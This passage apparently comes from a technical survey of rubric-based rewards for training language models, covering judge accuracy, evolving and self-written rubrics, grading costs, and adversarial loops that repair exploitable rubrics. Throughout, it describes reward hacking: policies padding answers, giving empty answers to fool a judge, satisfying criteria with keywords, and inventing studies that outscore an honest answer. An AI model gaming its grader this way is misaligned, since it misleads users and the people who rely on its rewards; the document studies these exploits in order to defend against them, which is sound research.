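Judges can also get worse at recognising wrong answers as the models producing them get stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then had each model judge solutions from all 15 without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The figures that Gupta and Joshi cite come from this study.

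The comparison used problems that every solver had gotten wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from a harder set. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, but a stronger model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently to the wrong answer, so the judge finds nothing that looks wrong.

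The effect on a reward could be large, because the index J can't exceed the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. In this example, J would be at most 0.68 with the weak solver's answers and 0.17 with the strong solver's. Even a judge that accepted every correct solution from the strong solver would provide only a faint signal.

A more capable judge is not always more accurate. On hard mathematics problems, judges' average accuracy on right and wrong solutions levelled off at around 65% as the judges became more capable. When the solutions came from strong models, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference. Judges often work out their own solution for comparison, and on hard problems that solution is more likely to be wrong.

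Zhou and colleagues compared different models, though, rather than one policy at different points in training. Gupta and Joshi think judges probably also lose accuracy as a policy improves, but say nobody has directly measured how far tests on fixed answers understate the errors a policy can exploit. Zhou and colleagues also didn't give the judges rubrics. A criterion that states the expected result might slow the decline in accuracy, because the judge wouldn't have to work out that result itself.

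### Updating the criteria during training

A model can look for new failures during training and add criteria to cover them. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, OpenAI's o3-mini compares answers from the current policy with those from an earlier version. For each prompt, it looks at eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and turns the important ones into new criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric before computing the rewards.

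Training on the human rubrics alone raised the policy's score by 5.6 points on both Scale AI sets. Adding o3-mini's criteria increased the gain to 7.8 points for everyday requests and 7.9 for science and mathematics. Humans wrote all the test rubrics, so the policy did not get credit simply for meeting o3-mini's criteria. But o3-mini finds failures by comparing answers from two versions of the policy, so it cannot detect a mistake that both versions make.

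*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to train an 8-billion-parameter research agent, which searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 used search results to write initial criteria for most of the roughly 9,000 prompts. During training, it also read all of the agent's answers to a prompt, together with the documents the agent had found, and added criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, a new criterion could penalise copying passages word for word to make citations look precise.

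To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues ranked the added criteria by how much their scores varied between rollouts. They removed those with no variation and kept only the highest-ranked of the rest, while the initial criteria stayed throughout. This saves the judge from scoring criteria that no longer distinguish between answers, but it could also remove a useful safeguard. Scores on a criterion against copying stop varying once every answer avoids copying. If that criterion is then removed, the policy might start copying again, as self-praise came back at Meta when the team removed the criteria against it.

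The agent's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during this training, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. The reward also included separate terms for formatting, searching and citations, so the evolving criteria may not account for all of the improvement.

A criterion can separate answers without measuring their quality. For example, half of the answers might use bullet points without being any better for it. Sheng and colleagues therefore keep a criterion only if meeting it correlates with reaching the correct final answer, with a correlation above 0.2 across the rollouts for a prompt. This test is sensible but needs an answer key, so it can't extend the method to clinical notes or legal memos.

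### Rubrics that evolve without human labels

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in covering prompts without human judgement. They used about 271,000 prompts and had one model, Qwen3-8B, both answer them and write the rubrics. A separate judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which stayed fixed during training, applied the rubrics. Training alternated between 50 steps on answering and 50 on writing rubrics.

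The rubric writer learned from pairs in which one answer was supposed to be better:

rubric reward = 0.7 × (judge's score for the better answer − its score for the worse one) + 0.3 if the format is valid

The pairs came mainly from the policy's own history. An answer from the current policy counted as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, so nobody had to label these pairs.

The resulting policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. A policy trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 reached 66.7%, and one trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B reached 67.5%. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it produced an average of up to 68.3%, so continuing to update it during policy training added only about one point.

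Li and colleagues also varied the size of the judge:

| Judge's parameters | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 67.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 69.3% |
| 4 billion | 66.5% |
| 8 billion | 67.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.0% |

A conference abstract of the work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reports 70.0% with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge. A very small judge can evidently work, but the scores show no clear trend with judge size, and differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

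The small judge could cope because the rubrics made the answers easier to check. In one geometry problem, the trained writer put 80% of the weight on a criterion that stated the expected answer, an area of 144, so the judge only had to look for that number. A small judge might do worse with RubricHub's long lists for medical answers, because fewer of those criteria can be checked by matching a value.

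But the rubric writer has to know the answer. If it gets the area wrong, most of the reward goes to answers with the same mistake. The policy is likely to make that mistake too because it is the same model, so on such problems the method comes close to rewarding the policy for agreeing with itself.

The assumption that later answers are better could also mislead the rubric writer. Quality slipped late in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge. Pairs drawn from that part of such a run would often have the worse answer marked as better, so the rubric writer would learn to favour worse answers. Li and colleagues saw no such collapse in 500 policy steps, but Shan and Shao list feedback loops and drifting criteria among the risks of updating a rubric and a policy together.

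### What people still contribute

The methods differ in how many prompts they can reach, whether they respond to new failures, and what they need from people.

| Method | New prompts | New failures during training | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Any | Only if someone adds a principle | A short list of principles |
| OpenRubrics | Any, once the rubric writer is trained | No | Preferences between answers, partly replaced by programs and reward models |
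| Online elicitation by Rezaei and colleagues | Only prompts with a starting rubric | Those that differ between two answers | In the experiments, a full rubric for every prompt |
| DR Tulu | Any that a web search can inform | Those that GPT-4.1 notices | Questions, many from real users |
| EvoLM | Any | Those that make earlier answers look worse | Prompts, but no labels or criteria |

To check how closely their rubrics matched expert judgement, Li and colleagues had the 1.7-billion-parameter judge use them to rank pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. Its rankings matched those from the physicians' rubrics on 58.4% of pairs, compared with 52.5% when it used rubrics from GPT-4.1 and about 50% for guessing. The method can write a rubric for any prompt, but these rubrics recovered little of what the physicians had asked for, although the small judge may account for some of the disagreement.

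## What does each method cost?

*EvoLM* needs no expert time. Having experts write rubrics costs far more than having a model apply them. In one published training run, a model graded every answer for about $12, while writing the same rubrics from scratch would probably have cost thousands of dollars. Self-assessment avoids that cost but needs extra computation to keep the grades usable.

### A simple cost model

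The cost of a rubric reward has two parts:

writing cost = prompts × hours per rubric × hourly pay

judging cost = prompts × epochs × rollouts × criteria × votes × price per verdict

An epoch is one pass through the prompts, and the number of votes is how many times the judge gives each verdict. Developers pay once to have the rubrics written and can reuse them, but they pay for judging in every run.

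In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give enough detail for a worked example. They built an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 321 prompts from Meta's AdvancedIF benchmark. Experts had already written the criteria, an average of 7.44 per prompt, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash was the judge. Training ran for 50 steps, each using 32 prompts with 8 rollouts per prompt. The settings and the $12 come from the paper, and the other figures in the table are derived from them.

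| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 50 × 32 × 8 | 12,800 |
| Verdicts, with one vote each | 12,800 × 7.44 | About 95,000 |
| Times each rubric was used | 12,800 ÷ 321 | About 40 |
| Judging cost per answer | $12 ÷ 12,800 | About 0.09 cents |
| Judging cost per verdict | $12 ÷ 95,000 | About 0.013 cents |

If people had given these verdicts at one minute each, the work would have taken about 1,600 hours.

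The $12 may be unusually low. Rao and Callison-Burch also used Gemini-3-Flash to grade short chemistry answers, at a cost of about 0.06 cents per verdict. At that rate, judging the training run would have cost about $60. Caching, a discount for text the model has recently processed, might explain the difference. Neither figure includes the computing time needed to train the policy.

### What changes the price of a verdict

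Longer answers cost more to grade because the judge has to process more text. In early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch graded long research reports with two judges, making 2,793 verdicts with each. Gemini-3-Flash cost $18.48, or about 0.7 cents per verdict, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $111.58, or about 4 cents. At those rates, the 95,000 verdicts in the training run would have cost about $630 with Gemini or $3,800 with Claude. Against the same criteria, reports from Google's research agent cost about five times as much to grade as those from xAI's because they were longer. Training therefore becomes more expensive if a policy learns to pad its answers.

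The choice of judge matters even more. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had dozens of models grade the same professional reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, using about half of the benchmark's 7,347 pairs of answers and criteria. The score in the table is agreement with experts, minus a penalty for favouring particular models' answers. The costs use 2025 list prices.

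| Judge | Reasons before its verdict | Total cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | $62.64 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | $41.46 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | $11.31 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | $7.92 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | $1.87 | 73.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes, briefly | $0.50 | 76.7 |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but the table shows that price and accuracy can be only weakly related. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash about four times as expensive and nearly 5 points more accurate. For Claude Sonnet 4, it tripled the cost and added less than a point.

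*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, uses OpenAI's small o4-mini as its judge to reduce cost. The model agreed with experts about as well as the more expensive GPT-4.1 did, and about as well as two experts agreed with each other. However, the test used ordinary answers, not those of a policy trained against the judge.

Grading all criteria in one call costs less than grading each in a separate call. Suppose a clinical note is 1,000 tokens long, the grading instructions are 500 tokens, and each of ten criteria is 30 tokens. The judge reads 15,300 tokens with separate calls and 1,800 with a single call. Rao and Callison-Burch still use separate calls by default, because when a judge sees all the criteria together, its verdict on one may affect its verdict on another. Caching reduces the cost of separate calls, since most of the text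 is the same in each.

### What experts' time costs

Few projects publish how many hours their rubrics took. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria. That is about 28 hours per question, or just over an hour per criterion. One expert wrote each question and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third reviewed the result independently.

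Wang and colleagues report that each *ProfBench* task took 10 to 20 hours. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria at some stage, which helps explain why the work took so long. Writing a rubric alone would take less time, because the reported hours also include devising the task and grading three answers.

Larger collections need many more people. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 legal and financial professionals to write 1,100 tasks, or about six each. HealthBench's 262 physicians averaged about 19 conversations each.

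Wang and colleagues say that their annotators often earned more per hour than full-time jobs in their professions pay, but give no dollar figure, so the table below assumes $100 an hour. It also assumes that each AdvancedIF rubric took one hour to write, and that training on research reports involves grading 80 answers per prompt (16 rollouts in each of five epochs). The price per verdict comes from Rao and Callison-Burch.

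| Example | Writing one rubric | Judging with it in one run |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF prompt, 40 answers, Gemini-3-Flash | $100 | $0.04 |
| Research question, 80 reports, Gemini-3-Flash | $2,800 | $14 |
| Research question, 80 reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2,800 | $82 |

On these assumptions, writing all 321 AdvancedIF rubrics would cost $32,100, compared with $12 for judging. Even if the experts needed only 15 minutes per rubric, writing them would cost about $8,000. For the research questions, judging with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost more than writing the rubrics only after about 2,700 reports per question.

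Judging answers can cost more than writing the rubric when many prompts share it. A general rubric for clinical notes that took ten hours to write would cost $1,000, and at 0.09 cents per answer, judging would cost as much after about 1.1 million notes. Judging can also be the larger cost when a model writes the rubrics, because a few model calls replace hours of expert work.

Having a model elaborate on human criteria doesn't reliably save expert time. When Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite their experts' criteria in more detail, the judge's agreement with human graders fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points. Adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study, raised agreement by up to about 4 points.

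### What self-assessment saves and what it spends

A policy that grades itself without a rubric avoids the cost of writing one. It also avoids fees for an outside judge, but these were only about $12 in the *Autorubric* run. Most of the saving therefore comes from not paying experts to write rubrics. Model-written rubrics also avoid that expense, and they keep the judge separate from the policy.

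Some forms of self-assessment add almost no computation. A majority vote reuses answers that GRPO has already generated, and *LaSeR* gets its score from one extra token. Grading against a checklist requires more computation, especially with the repeated votes that Dash and colleagues used to stabilise it. With their eight votes per criterion, the *Autorubric* run would have needed about 762,000 verdicts instead of 95,000. The policy would also have needed labelled examples and extra training as a judge.

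Extra votes may not be worth the cost outside self-assessment either. Rao and Callison-Burch had three models grade 80 chatbot conversations and tested panels of three or five copies of each. The panels raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2 to 4 points. A panel of all three models was less accurate than Gemini-3-Flash alone. They ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of these differences, but the panels cost several times as much as a single judge.

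### Checking one likely fault

A long answer can have dozens of facts to check, but a single error is enough to show that it isn't fully correct. *RLAC* (2025) uses this to reduce the number of checks. A second model, the critic, reads the answer and picks out a likely fault, such as a wrong date in a biography. An outside validator then checks only that point. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0. If not, the rewards are reversed. Training both models this way teaches the critic to find the mistakes the answering model currently makes.

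The main test used biographies of 120 people, with Wikipedia as the validator's source. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote ten biographies per person, and the critic proposed four faults for each biography, or 4,800 checks in total. The full run used 76,800 checks, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every fact. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exhaustive method.

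In programming, where the critic proposes test cases, *RLAC* used about a quarter as many test runs per problem as the comparison method (96 instead of about 357) and scored slightly higher. The difference in total test runs was larger, 192,000 against 7.86 million, because *RLAC* also trained on only 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. These counts exclude the compute needed to run and train the critic, which was as large as the policy in the biography experiments.

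*RLAC* depends on a reliable validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's results with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training. Most faults in clinical notes and legal memos can't be checked against a source like Wikipedia, so the validator would usually have to be another judge model. *RLAC* would then need fewer verdicts, but each wrong one would matter more because it would decide the whole reward.

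### Training on a rubric without a judge

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, keep the rubric but remove the judge from training. They start with two copies of the same model. The student sees only the prompt and writes one answer. The teacher, which stays fixed, sees the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and computes how likely each possible next token would be. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

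loss = average over tokens of D(student's probabilities without the rubric, teacher's probabilities with it)

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a rubric requires a follow-up plan with a date. After the words "follow-up in", the teacher might give a higher probability to "two weeks" than to "due course", and the student learns this at that point in the note. GRPO would give the whole note a single score, without showing which words contributed to it.

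Rezaei and colleagues compared their method with GRPO runs that used 16 rollouts per prompt over five epochs. Even with all criteria graded in one call, these runs needed 80 judge calls per prompt, or about 1.0 million for the medical prompts and 1.6 million for the science prompts. Their own method needed no judge calls, which also avoided delays from slow judges, rate limits and failed calls, but the teacher still had to process every answer.

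Across four small Qwen models, the new method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, about the same as GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (5.9 and 4.5). With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO matched the new method on the medical test and scored higher on the science test, 39.2 to 35.9.

The method also limited padding in one model family, Qwen-2.5, where GRPO's final answers were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In a check of one medical run, GRPO raised the share of false claims from 30.5% to 45.1%, while the new method raised it to 35.1%. These figures are approximate because another model identified the false claims.

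The cost of writing a rubric for each training prompt remains even without a judge. The student also can't learn more than the teacher gains from the rubric. Showing the original models the rubric raised their medical scores by 43 to 46 points, but training produced only about a fifth of that improvement. Before training, developers can measure how much the rubric improves scores, as a cheap but imperfect guide to whether the method is worth trying.

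### Using a judge only after a rejection

When a program can check part of the work, a small judge can handle just the uncertain cases. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers are correct. But in an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, often because the checker had misread the notation or format. Developers can therefore trust the acceptances and send only the rejections to a judge. If the program accepts 60% of answers, this cuts judge calls by 60%.

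Restoring wrongly rejected answers can improve training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy scored 54.46 after training with this correction, compared with 51.82 without it.

The judge still has to be strict, because the policy could learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts. Combining the audit with the language model's error rates on MATH-500 gives a rough estimate that, out of 100 rejected answers, the language model would accept about 32 correct ones and about 21 wrong ones.

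Checking with a program suits only rubric criteria for which a pass reliably means the criterion is met. Counting bullet points is reliable in this way, but searching for "911" is not.

### When a cheap judge wastes the run

A judge with a low price per verdict is a poor choice if the policy learns the wrong thing from it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with a 4-billion-parameter judge levelled off at a reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge. In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed after the policy learned to exploit the judge, mostly by giving empty answers.

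The cost model should therefore include failed runs:

cost per successful run = (training cost + judging cost) ÷ share of runs that succeed

Suppose each run costs $5,000 for training, plus $50 for a weak judge or $500 for a strong one. If half the runs with the weak judge fail and every run with the strong one succeeds, a successful run costs an average of $10,100 with the weak judge and $5,500 with the strong one. These invented figures show why saving on the judge makes little sense when training is the larger expense.

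In the *Autorubric* experiment, the policy's score on separate prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45, so roughly half of the $12 went to training that made the policy worse. Rao and Callison-Burch could keep the better version because they tested the policy every five steps.

Evaluating a model can cost more than computing the rewards used to train it. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one HealthBench evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 at up to $300, 25 times the judging cost of the whole *Autorubric* run.

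## How does a run, evaluate and patch loop repair a rubric?

Keeping an earlier version of the policy, as Rao and Callison-Burch did, limits the damage but leaves the rubric as easy to exploit as before. A repair loop fixes the rubric itself by running it on answers, evaluating whether the better answer wins, and patching the criteria if it doesn't. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) added such a loop to training in which a model writes its own tasks and rubrics. Their small policy scored 10.9 points higher on a physician-written benchmark with the additions than without them. Only 2.7 of those points came from attacking the rubrics, and the rest came from improving the instructions for writing them.

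### Why proofreading a rubric is not enough

Models are bad at finding a rubric's flaws just by reading it, though this would take less compute than running the loop. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to good rubrics, then asked two other models which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it compared the two texts and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose correctly 15% of the time from the texts and 76% from the answers.

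Both models did worse than guessing on the texts, perhaps because the longer rubric looked more thorough. The flaws in a reasonable-sounding criterion often become clear only when someone follows it.

### The loop, step by step

Dai and colleagues' method has the following steps before training starts on a task.

1. A proposer model receives a general description of the target work, but no example tasks. It writes a clinician's request, retrieves medical passages about it, and uses them to write the full task and a short rubric.
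2. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that earns as many points as possible while being as useless as possible. It has to withhold everything it would need to know or work out, and it may not invent facts.
3. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
4. A judge scores both answers, taking the majority of three verdicts on each criterion. If the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, the task can go into training.
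5. Otherwise, a model rewrites the task and the rubric with both answers in view, and the adversary attacks the new version. The rewrite replaces the original only if the adversary does less well against it than before.
6. After at most two rounds of repair, the task goes into training even if the adversary still wins.

Nearly 99% of the proposer's rubrics failed the first test. Typical failures were criteria that required an answer to "mention" a topic, which the adversary could satisfy with a keyword. Dai and colleagues keep the tasks that still fail after repair because the repaired rubrics are better than the originals and discarding the tasks would leave a narrower set.

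The loop continues during training, with the policy's own answers in place of the adversary's. The policy writes eight answers to each task. The judge scores them with the rubric, and a referee model that isn't given the rubric sorts them into tiers by quality. When the top-scoring answer falls outside the best tier and an answer in the best tier scores at least 0.15 lower, the loop treats the first as an exploit and the second as the honest answer. It sends the pairs with the largest disagreement to the repair step.

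### The rule for accepting a criterion

To repair a rubric, a model proposes one to five new criteria, and the judge applies each of them to both the honest answer and the exploit. A criterion that rewards content stays only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, while one that penalises a fault stays only if the exploit has the fault and the honest answer doesn't. The model's reasons for proposing a criterion don't affect whether it stays.

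One of the tasks concerned injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. The exploit earned all 19 points and the better answer 9, so the scores were 1.00 and 0.47. The repair added a criterion worth 6 points for a specific consequence of missing such an injury, which only the better answer gave. With 25 points now available, the scores become

exploit: 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76

better answer: (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60

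The exploit still leads by 0.16, down from 0.53, so one good criterion isn't always enough. In the main run, exploits led by 0.40 on average when the loop detected them, and each accepted criterion reduced the lead by about 0.23.

One weakness of the rule is that it tests a criterion on very few answers. One accepted criterion awards points for stating that roughly 30% of certain dislocations compress structures in the chest. An excellent answer that explains the danger without giving the percentage could lose those points.

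*Rubrics on Trial* includes a test for criteria that seem useful only because deleting what they require makes an answer worse. For example, if a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, a proposed criterion might require the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. If a model deletes those steps from an answer, only "29" is left, so the criterion seems to have improved the answer. But a single sentence saying that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3 would also have been a good justification. Yang, Pan and colleagues therefore have a model write the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edit it to comply. They keep the criterion only if this edit also makes the answer better. With both the deletion test and this one, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 79.2% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 76.1% with the deletion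 test alone.

### An example: falls and blood thinners

One of Dai and colleagues' tasks concerns an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots and strokes. Anticoagulants prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. The patient has fallen repeatedly in the past year and had bleeding in the digestive tract three years ago. The family has heard that falls rule out anticoagulants. The answer should explain how to weigh the risks of stroke and bleeding against each other.

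The first rubric gave credit for naming the standard tools for estimating these risks. The exploit named them but made two mistakes that the rubric didn't penalize. It gave the patient one point for age on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, the scale for stroke risk, although anyone aged 75 or older gets two. It also recommended a reduced dose of the anticoagulant apixaban. The usual rule allows this only if the patient meets at least two of three conditions, on age, weight and kidney function. This patient is old enough to meet the age condition, but the task doesn't give their weight or kidney function.

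The repair added criteria that check whether the answer calculates the score correctly and justifies the dose. The reward for the policy's rollouts then fell from 0.94 to 0.48. Before the repair, the policy could gain almost no more reward on this task, even though it had learned to give an answer that understated the stroke risk. It can now gain much more by getting the details right.

A fall in reward doesn't prove that a patch is good, because an absurd criterion would lower it too. In this case, though, the new criteria follow published rules. Across all patched tasks, the average reward fell from 0.71 to 0.55 for the smaller policy and from 0.69 to 0.51 for a larger one, but nobody checked all those patches against medical references.

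### How the proposer learns from earlier exploits

Dai and colleagues use another model, the meta-optimizer, to rewrite the proposer's instructions during training, so that it doesn't keep making mistakes that have to be repaired one rubric at a time. An analyst model first examines 20 graded answers, about half of them the worst available, and decides for each whether the policy failed a fair task, the task or rubric was faulty, or the policy succeeded. Only failures on fair tasks are a reason to write more tasks of that type.

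The proposer also receives a short memo of known exploits. By the seventeenth version, its instructions were to avoid verbs such as "mentions", "discusses" and "considers", and to write each criterion as a claim that is true or false, with a detail such as a threshold, a dose or a consequence.

The model that writes the memo could reduce the adversary's lead simply by making rubrics easier, since honest answers would then score higher. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues give each version of the memo a score, where lower is better:

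memo score = adversary's average lead + 2 × max(0, rise in the honest score − 0.02)

The loop measures the rise in the honest score from the first version. If a new memo reduces the adversary's lead from 0.40 to 0.35 but the honest score has risen by 0.10, the memo score is 0.35 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.51. This is worse than 0.40, so the loop goes back to the earlier version.

### What the loop added to training

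Dai and colleagues tested the policies on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The scoring includes a small penalty for answers longer than 2,000 characters. In the "generation only" runs, a proposer with fixed instructions wrote the tasks and rubrics, which were not repaired.

| Policy and helpers | Untrained | Generation only | Full loop | Gain from the loop |
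|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, with a GPT model in the other roles | 0.329 | 0.424 | 0.533 | 10.9 points |
| 27 billion parameters, with a GPT model in the other roles | 0.374 | 0.392 | 0.516 | 12.4 points |
| 9 billion parameters, with a frozen copy of itself in the other roles | 0.348 | 0.418 | 0.521 | 10.3 points |
| The same, without retrieval | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.421 | 4.0 points |

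For the first row, another run used the meta-optimizer without the adversary, and the policy scored 0.506. Better instructions for the proposer therefore account for 8.2 of the 10.9 points, and the adversary for 2.7. A 2.7-point difference between single runs is small, so part of it could be chance. The adversary seems to help most with difficult tasks, where it raised the score from 0.370 to 0.427. These figures imply that the score on typical tasks hardly changed.

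The gain in the first row came almost entirely from writing tasks such as discharge summaries and referral letters. Their score rose from 0.199 to 0.590, while consultation and research tasks each improved by half a point. Writing tasks make up 27% of the benchmark, so they contributed about 10.6 of the 10.9 points. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that these documents have a fixed form, and an unrepaired rubric mostly rewards reproducing it. Some of the improvement probably came from shorter answers, because the gain on writing tasks was 29.6 points before the adjustment for length and 39.1 after it. With the 27-billion-parameter policy, all three kinds of task improved by about 10 to 15 points.

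The third row is the most surprising, because Dash and colleagues' policy didn't improve when a fixed copy of it did the grading. One difference is that the rubrics in the third row came from retrieved medical passages and could include the correct value, which makes grading easier. The result also held up when OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the benchmark's official judge, graded the same answers, with a gain of 12.3 points.

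Without retrieval, the policy had to recall the facts that the repaired rubrics required. Its score rose by 12.3 points on difficult tasks but fell by 4.8 on typical ones. Even the run that used no models other than copies of the policy drew on a medical database and web search, so it was not fully self-contained.

The training also helped in other professions. Dai and colleagues took the 27-billion-parameter policies trained on medical tasks and tested them on the harder legal and financial questions in PRBench and on the reports in ProfBench.

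| Test | Untrained | Gain from generation only | Gain from the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench Hard, 550 tasks | 0.189 | 1.2 points | 6.6 points |
| ProfBench, 40 tasks | 0.345 | 4.7 points | 8.0 points |

The policy probably learned to commit to specific statements and support them, which rubrics in most professions reward. It can't have learned tax law from questions about medicine. The ProfBench result is less certain because it comes from only 40 tasks.

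### What kinds of exploit appeared

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 exploit cases from runs aimed at HealthBench Professional, PRBench and ProfBench. Each case is a pair of the policy's answers on which the rubric and the referee disagreed. A GPT-5.5 model sorted the cases by what had gone wrong, so the share of cases in each category is an estimate.

| Problem | Medicine | Law and finance | Science and business | All |
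|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for something wrong or unsafe in the answer | 33% | 39% | 22% | 33% |
| Wording so loose that a passing mention counts, or a correct synonym doesn't | 35% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| No real exploit, because the referee's choice was not better | 12% | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| A criterion that is wrong, out of date or arbitrary | 9% | 14% | 32% | 14% |
| A demand for evidence that the judge can't check | 10% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
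| No credit for something the task needed | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The most common problem fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics mostly reward content and rarely penalise errors. In one case, the policy wrote a business report that treated the whole market as the client's own revenue and recommended immediate entry. That report scored 0.68 and the better one scored 0.32, because the three criteria covered only the arithmetic of market size.

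Demanding evidence can also reward fabrication. One medical rubric required named studies with sample sizes on a question that no trial had addressed. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, while an honest answer that reported the lack of trials scored 0.14.

These cases reveal a gap in the adversary's instructions. The adversary has to leave content out and may not invent any, but the policy's exploits usually add wrong content. The attacks before training therefore can't find the most common kind of exploit, and the loop can catch it only after the policy has produced it and received some reward for it.

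### Confirming a defect before repairing it

*RubricArmor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lets the attacker make false statements. In its simplest example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that adds that Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

An attack must produce an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. A quality judge that never sees the rubric must also confirm that the answer has the defect the attacker describes and that the defect does substantial harm. These tests do not use an honest answer for comparison. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the attack now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the change catches the defect without excluding valid answers. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted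 revision.

The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written in a single step managed 70.1%, and the best competing method 74.0%. *RubricArmor* also reports what happens without parts of the attack:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single-step rubric, no repair | 70.1% |
| The attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.7% |
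| A model writes an answer that satisfies the rubric, with no deliberate defect and no confirmation | 72.8% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

The second row is another case of a model criticising a rubric without running it, and it helps little. The full method didn't do better by making rubrics longer, since the average number of criteria on one group of tests rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

The improvement depends on the model that writes the rubrics. On the JudgeBench tests, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, whose first drafts were already good.

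Yang, Zhang and colleagues made rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and trained three small policies on them. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general-purpose benchmarks, though often by a small margin. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with the repaired rubrics, compared with 30.8 for the next-best rubrics. They did not select the training requests for medical content or use the physicians' criteria in the repairs.

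Confirming a defect before repairing the rubric makes the repair less likely to penalize a good answer. However, the same underlying model served as attacker, quality judge, repair model and reviewer, so the quality judge may share the attacker's blind spots even though it is independent of the rubric. If it wrongly confirms a defect, the mistake can end up in the rubric.

### Training the rubric writer alongside the policy

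Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, change the rubric writer instead of patching individual rubrics. The policy and the rubric writer share one base model, with a small set of extra weights for each role, and both learn at every training step. The policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a separate judge scores every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score. The rubric writer's reward is

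¼ × (spread of the scores + variety of the criteria + similarity to the physicians' rubric + improvement when the policy revises its answers)

No model tries to write a bad answer that scores well, although Ding and colleagues call the method adversarial. The spread term rewards rubrics that give different scores to the policy's answers, regardless of which answer scores highest. The physicians' rubrics determine which answers should score higher, and they are also used to measure the improvement in the last term.

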